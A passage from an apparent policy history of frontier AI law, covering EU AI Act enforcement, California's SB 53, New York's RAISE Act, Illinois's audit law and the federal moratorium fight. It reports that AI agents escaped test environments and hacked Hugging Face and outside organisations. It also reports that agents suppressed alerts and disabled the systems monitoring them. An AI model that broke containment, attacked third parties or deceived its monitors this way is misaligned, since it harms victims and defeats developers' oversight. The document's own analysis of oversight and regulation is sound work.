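The omnibus therefore delayed the part of the Act that the Commission designed in 2021, while the part that negotiators added under pressure in 2023 went ahead on time. One reason is that companies were still waiting for standards for high-risk systems, but developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice.

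Older models get extra time to comply, which can look arbitrary. Grok 4, released in July 2025, has until August 2027, while GPT-5 had to comply from its release on 7 August 2025. The extension will probably matter little, because developers replace their leading models so often that few people are likely to be using Grok 4 when it ends.

### The AI Office starts to enforce

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it expected to intensify after August 2026. If these dialogues fail, the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson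 Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the same powers.

The Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández counted 40 employees working on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Bengio, Anderljung, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard as members, so four of the people who wrote the code now advise the officials who enforce the Act.

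The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Most of the requests concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.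 A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

By then, models had begun to act in ways the code calls loss of control. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, added that three real companies had been victims of a Google model. She also reported that OpenAI had not filed a report that the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

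On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and said a recall was possible in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

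The scientific panel contributed questions, having held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems). The Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, said information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. That seems fair, though the AI Office needs to know what went wrong before it can order the right safeguards.

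### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers models before they go on the market, which the negotiators left unclear in 2023. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point, and Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market. The Commission answers that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

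The text supports both readings. Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, and developers must notify the Commission before they finish training, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that wording seems meant for planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test an agent on Hugging Face.

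The Commission has a much better case if the developer also sells the model in the EU. A failed test then shows how well the company manages the risks of a product already subject to the Act. The case is weakest for a model that a company uses only internally, and withdrawing it from the market would achieve nothing because nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

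## 2025: California's expert report and SB 53

Newsom convened his working group on frontier models to supply the evidence he thought SB 1047 lacked. One of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had argued publicly against the bill. Two of the bill's defenders, Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, reviewed the group's draft in March 2025. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. It took no position on any particular bill, but Scott Wiener drew on it heavily for his second attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September.

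### The working group's argument

Bommasani and colleagues rejected the view, held by many opponents of SB 1047, that legislators should wait for demonstrable risks. They wanted policymakers to use predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that had already happened, because the science of testing AI was too immature to offer anything like medicine's randomised trials. They noted that experts disagreed about how likely severe harm was, and about whether and when artificial general intelligence would arrive, so they recommended laws that would generate better evidence rather than laws based on a single forecast.

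The report drew its historical cases from the internet, consumer products and energy. The internet's early designers made choices that later engineers found hard to reverse, which is a reason to think about safety early. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking caused cancer and disputed it in public for decades. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company cast doubt on the science. In both industries, the people who knew most about the danger worked for companies that had a reason not to disclose it.

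The group called its answer "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but they would have to disclose those practices, and outsiders would check them. The report recommended whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because cigarette makers hid what they knew, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Outside checks are therefore at least as important as disclosure, which can't reveal a danger that nobody has found.

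In its final report in June, the group added that evidence had grown since the March draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that developers might lose control of their models. In May, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

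Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to decide a rule's purpose before choosing what its threshold would measure, and to let the state later replace the measure itself, not just the number. They named eight frontier models as of March 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. SB 53 still set its threshold at 10^26 operations, although by Epoch AI's estimates only Grok 3 of the eight was clearly above that level, and R1 had used about a twenty-fifth of it.

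### How SB 53 took shape

In early 2025 SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster CalCompute. On 9 July, the day before the EU's code of practice came out, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he was adding disclosure duties for the largest companies, based on the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

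An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to report incidents to the attorney general and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It also removed the attorney general's power to update that definition (the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

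### Which companies and which dangers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving computation to later stages of training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties.

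To count as a frontier developer, a developer must have used that much compute itself. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer, so SB 53 does not need the fine-tuning thresholds that legislators argued over in 2024.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

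- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a human directed them. The second item in SB 53's definition seems to exclude an attack on a power grid if a criminal guides the model through it step by step, no matter how many people the attack kills.

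### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

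Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. For smaller developers, the report is mostly basic information, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers can include this information in the system card, the document about capabilities and safety that many companies already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

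SB 53 also covers models that developers use internally. A developer may use its best model for its own research for months before selling it, if it ever does. Large developers must address the risks of this use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

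Every frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

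Deception is the only item on the list that counts even if it harms no person or property. It doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it, because companies would then have a reason to stop running such tests. Developers must report within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised yearly totals, but the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests.

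### Whistleblowers, penalties and updates

SB 53 protects employees who tell state or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and tell the person who complained each month what they have done about it. If an employee shows that a complaint contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

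But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing the group. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer on another team who reports a violation, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers are quite likely when the law sets so few standards.

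The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that could face this penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU could fine the same company 15 million euros. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider whether companies could tell before training if a new definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this. Only the legislature can change the definitions. In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may become dangerous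 and need further legislation.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
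| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Developer explains how it uses third parties |
| Internal use | No separate report | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
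| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who deal with critical risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost if the violation caused harm, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Thresholds | A state agency updates them | A state department advises the legislature |

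In July 2024, Anthropic had proposed that companies publish an honest plan of their own design and be liable if the plan was poor. SB 53 comes close to the first requirement but leaves out the liability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the loss of liability and safety provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

The victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, since SB 53 leaves existing duties in place. They could also compare what the company did with its published framework. But SB 53 would not have stopped the company from releasing the model, as long as it had followed its own framework and described the risks honestly.

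### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed

Opponents fought SB 53 more quietly than they had fought SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they were complaining about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspaper articles.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. It would have preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to act in time. It also argued that without a legal duty, competition would tempt companies to publish less about safety. A company that intends to keep publishing has a commercial interest in its rivals having to do the same.

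OpenAI (2025) warned that California could slow innovation without improving safety, and compared state AI laws to imaginary state rules that might have hampered transistors during the Space Race. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

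OpenAI had just signed the EU code, which is stricter than SB 53 in most respects, so the proposal would not have lowered the written standard much, but it would have weakened enforcement. The European Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, agreements with federal agencies were voluntary, and California would have had no power to act if a company broke the code or an agreement. Legislators granted a small part of the request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's.

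OpenAI also argued that small companies could not afford to comply. This objection is weak because the law's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

### The first dispute: GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It made voluntary documents binding, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

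In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this category required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it judged this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the law's sponsors, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

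The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no penalty over the release. Even if OpenAI was right, the dispute exposes a flaw in the law. Companies write their own rules, so they can benefit from keeping them vague, and they can amend inconvenient ones before a release. Still, a year earlier the same complaint would have been only about a broken promise, not a violation of law.

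### The Hugging Face hack

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

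SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours if the models were large and costly enough, because its list of incidents included a model acting without a user's request. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original draft. Wiener has a good case on this point, because the working group had recommended incident reports to learn about problems early, but SB 53 mostly requires them only after harm has occurred.

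On 21 August OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaching another company's security and reaching its confidential data, and to better secure the whole development process against models that try to escape. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

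Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules might be needed but could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newcomers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The risk to newcomers would be small if legislators kept the revenue test.

The legislative session was nearly over, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) records no such amendment. The state adopted two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors from 2029. On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on compulsory independent verification, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting, all of which were in a bill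 he had vetoed two years earlier.

### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

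Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

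The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta seeks penalties under the unfair competition law of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents. Two remedies that SB 53 doesn't provide are more serious threats to OpenAI. Bonta wants court orders that would force it to change its practices, and he has made a claim on its profits.

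One passage in the complaint is close to SB 53's wording. As Boone reports, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, and he notes that the company had found that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this outside a test designed to provoke it, and the risk of catastrophe rose materially, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't know whether OpenAI filed one.

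### Did the law only write down what companies already did?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The legislature partly agreed, finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

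The criticism is largely right about frameworks and transparency reports. The largest developers were already publishing both, and the law didn't require better ones. But it made them harder to abandon, which has some value when a company is behind its competitors and safety work is expensive. The summaries on internal use, the duty to report deception and the monthly updates to whistleblowers went beyond common practice, so it is unfair to judge SB 53 by the published documents alone.

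*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Cuéllar and several others who worked on the 2025 report also contributed to this one, so they are partly assessing their own idea. The report still finds substantial gaps, and says California needs more capacity for independent evaluation, more information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a vague one is hard to enforce.

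The "verify" half of the approach is therefore still weak. SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a model, and a company can satisfy the third-party clause by explaining how it uses third parties. The Office of Emergency Services can compare a company's confidential summaries with its public statements, but the company writes both.

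## 2025 to 2026: New York and Illinois add to the California model

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law in California. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators promised to replace most of its text.

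### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model (trained on its answers) if the computing cost more than $5 million, a provision that California's SB 53 does not have. At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold.

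The bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million would therefore have had no duties, despite the clause. The clause would mainly have stopped large companies from treating smaller, cheaper versions of their leading models as exempt.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Before deploying a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The developer also had to assess whether the model could help create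 another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, an early reference to AI that builds AI.

A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as development and testing. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court to order the developer to stop.

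### What Hochul changed

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass agreed changes to it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless its text was replaced with California's. After a compromise, she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

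Hochul complained in her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The June text did not specify how much risk was unreasonable, and neither does the amended law, which leaves each company to decide.

The amendments removed the ban on unsafe deployment, the distillation clause and the attorney general's express power to seek court orders. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the test based on computing costs with one based on annual revenue of $500 million. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that the new test exempts start-ups with billions in venture capital but little revenue. It also says the old test would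 have covered Chinese companies. That is doubtful for DeepSeek, because its training runs in 2025 seem to have cost only a few million dollars each.

The sponsors did get some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. Large developers must also disclose their main owners and pay for a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

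This office is probably the most valuable gain, because it can write rules. The New York State Legislature's amendments let the office consider new reporting and publication requirements without a new law, though it could hardly use this power to restore the ban on unsafe deployment. Bores argued that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

The narrower definition of an incident may prove the most serious loss. The June text counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If Hochul had signed that text unchanged, it would have taken effect in March 2026, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack that July, provided its models were large enough to be covered. The amended law uses California's list of incidents, and the hack did not match any of them.

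Some specialists have confused the two versions of the New York law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) presents the $100 million cost test and the 100-person threshold as current New York law, but both come from the June version.

### The Illinois Act

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, both in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53. From New York's law it takes the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the requirement to disclose owners, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can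 sue to collect these penalties.

The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't need a safety framework under it until January 2028. From then on they must also hire an outside auditor every year, which no other state requires. The audit works like this:

1. **Choosing the auditor.** The developer picks and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
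2. **Access.** The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking.
3. **Examination.** The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and followed it, met the law's rules on transparency reports and made honest statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.
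4. **The report.** The auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and describes the methods used. The lead auditor signs it.
5. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
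6. **Enforcement.** The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework.

An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. The auditor can't stop a release, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to alert the state to a danger. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

### Can anyone carry out the audits?

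When a committee first discussed the bill, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators then added the rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, still asked Pritzker to veto the bill or remove the audit requirement. Writing for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) objected that the bill required audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" when none existed for frontier model safety. Bos added that no one certified such auditors and the bill assigned no organization to do so, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a penalty of up to $3 million.

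The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits (Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) responds that auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that their task is fairly modest, because they check whether a company complies with its own framework, not whether its model is safe.

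The second reply is better. If a company promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test before every release, an auditor can check whether it did, even if experts disagree about what makes a good test. Bos also overstates the legal danger, since companies are penalized for not having an audit, not for failing one. But she is right that no one is required to write the missing standards. California's voluntary system of state-approved auditors, adopted later in 2026, may fill part of the gap.

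The audit's modest scope makes it feasible but also limits its value. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The audit is less useful still when the framework is vague, because the auditor has little to check. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording required, and OpenAI could have hired a more agreeable auditor the next year.

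The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, objected to the cost for companies with few or no lawyers, though such companies rarely have $500 million in revenue. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, answered that $500 million will not be much money as the industry grows. A company with that much revenue can still afford an auditor, however.

### Why a stricter law passed so easily

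The clearest change since 2025 was in OpenAI's position. It had warned against SB 53, and as late as April 2026 it backed another Illinois bill, which Anthropic opposed (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). By May both companies supported SB 315. Anthropic, which had also endorsed SB 53, helped shape the bill's amendments and said the law would make leading laboratories' voluntary practices a baseline for all of them.

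OpenAI called its new approach "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts the same rules nationally. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the three core elements. He also warned against "policy creep" and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI therefore had a reason to support a modest state law that Congress might copy. California already required it to publish a framework, so the main new cost was an audit, which its largest American competitors would also have to pay for.

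The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights lists three trade associations among the bill's opponents: the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. TechNet, another industry group, said auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations". But these groups were asking Pritzker to protect AI developers from a law that two of the leading developers wanted. Legislatures had also comfortably passed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but governors stopped or weakened them. On the evening SB 315 passed, Pritzker promised to sign it.

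The bill was stricter than SB 53, but it still did not ban dangerous releases or create new liability to victims. The law firm Akerman argues that by relying on disclosure and private audits, the bill avoided the "constitutional and political landmines" of regulating a new technology. Legislators also had better evidence of danger than in 2024. Wisor testified that three leading companies had found in their own tests that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

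### Do three states make a national standard?

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by 10^26 training operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. All three require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
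|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Other incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
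| Broad power to write rules | No | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of owners, and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal rules accepted instead | For incident reports | For incident reports | Only if they also require audits |

When only two states had laws, Hochul was already describing a "unified benchmark," Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. After Illinois joined, Davis Wright Tremaine called the result a de facto national compliance standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois legislators estimated that the three states had about 40% of the American AI market but only 20% of the population.

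The claim is largely right for published documents. Developers release the same model across the country, and people in Texas can read a framework posted online for California. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed for all three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the laws reach any developer whose models are available in these states, wherever it is based. This also weakens NetChoice's warning that developers would leave Illinois, since moving their offices would not free them from the law.

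Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal use to agencies in California, New York and Illinois. These documents are exempt from public-records requests, so officials elsewhere have no right to see them. Only officials of the three states can enforce these laws. Their attorneys general can sue, and agencies in New York and Illinois can fine developers $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements. New York's new office could soon add requirements that the other two states lack, and Congress could override all three laws. The states have no common standard of safety, because no state sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

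The Illinois audit requirement also starts late for a technology moving this fast. Wisor said model capabilities double every four months. By that rough measure, models would become about 27 times as capable in the 19 months between the House vote and January 2028, when the law first requires developers to hire auditors. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that unless somebody deliberately slowed development, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which is before the audit requirement begins.

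## 2025 to 2026: Advocacy groups, industry money and the attempt to override state laws

The House of Representatives voted to block all three state laws before any of them had been enacted. On 13 May 2025, when SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills, its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws about AI models and systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* explains that states could still have passed AI laws, but were unlikely to if they couldn't enforce them.

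Federal law preempts state law when it overrides it. Republicans put a provision to preempt state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. According to IAPP, the provision covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, with an exemption for criminal penalties.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. But the Byrd rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of funding. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive new money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the new money at $500 million. In Transformer's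 *The moratorium fight continues*, the law professor Gabriel Weil called the funding condition a "fig leaf" and expected the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, to reject it, but the parliamentarian accepted it.

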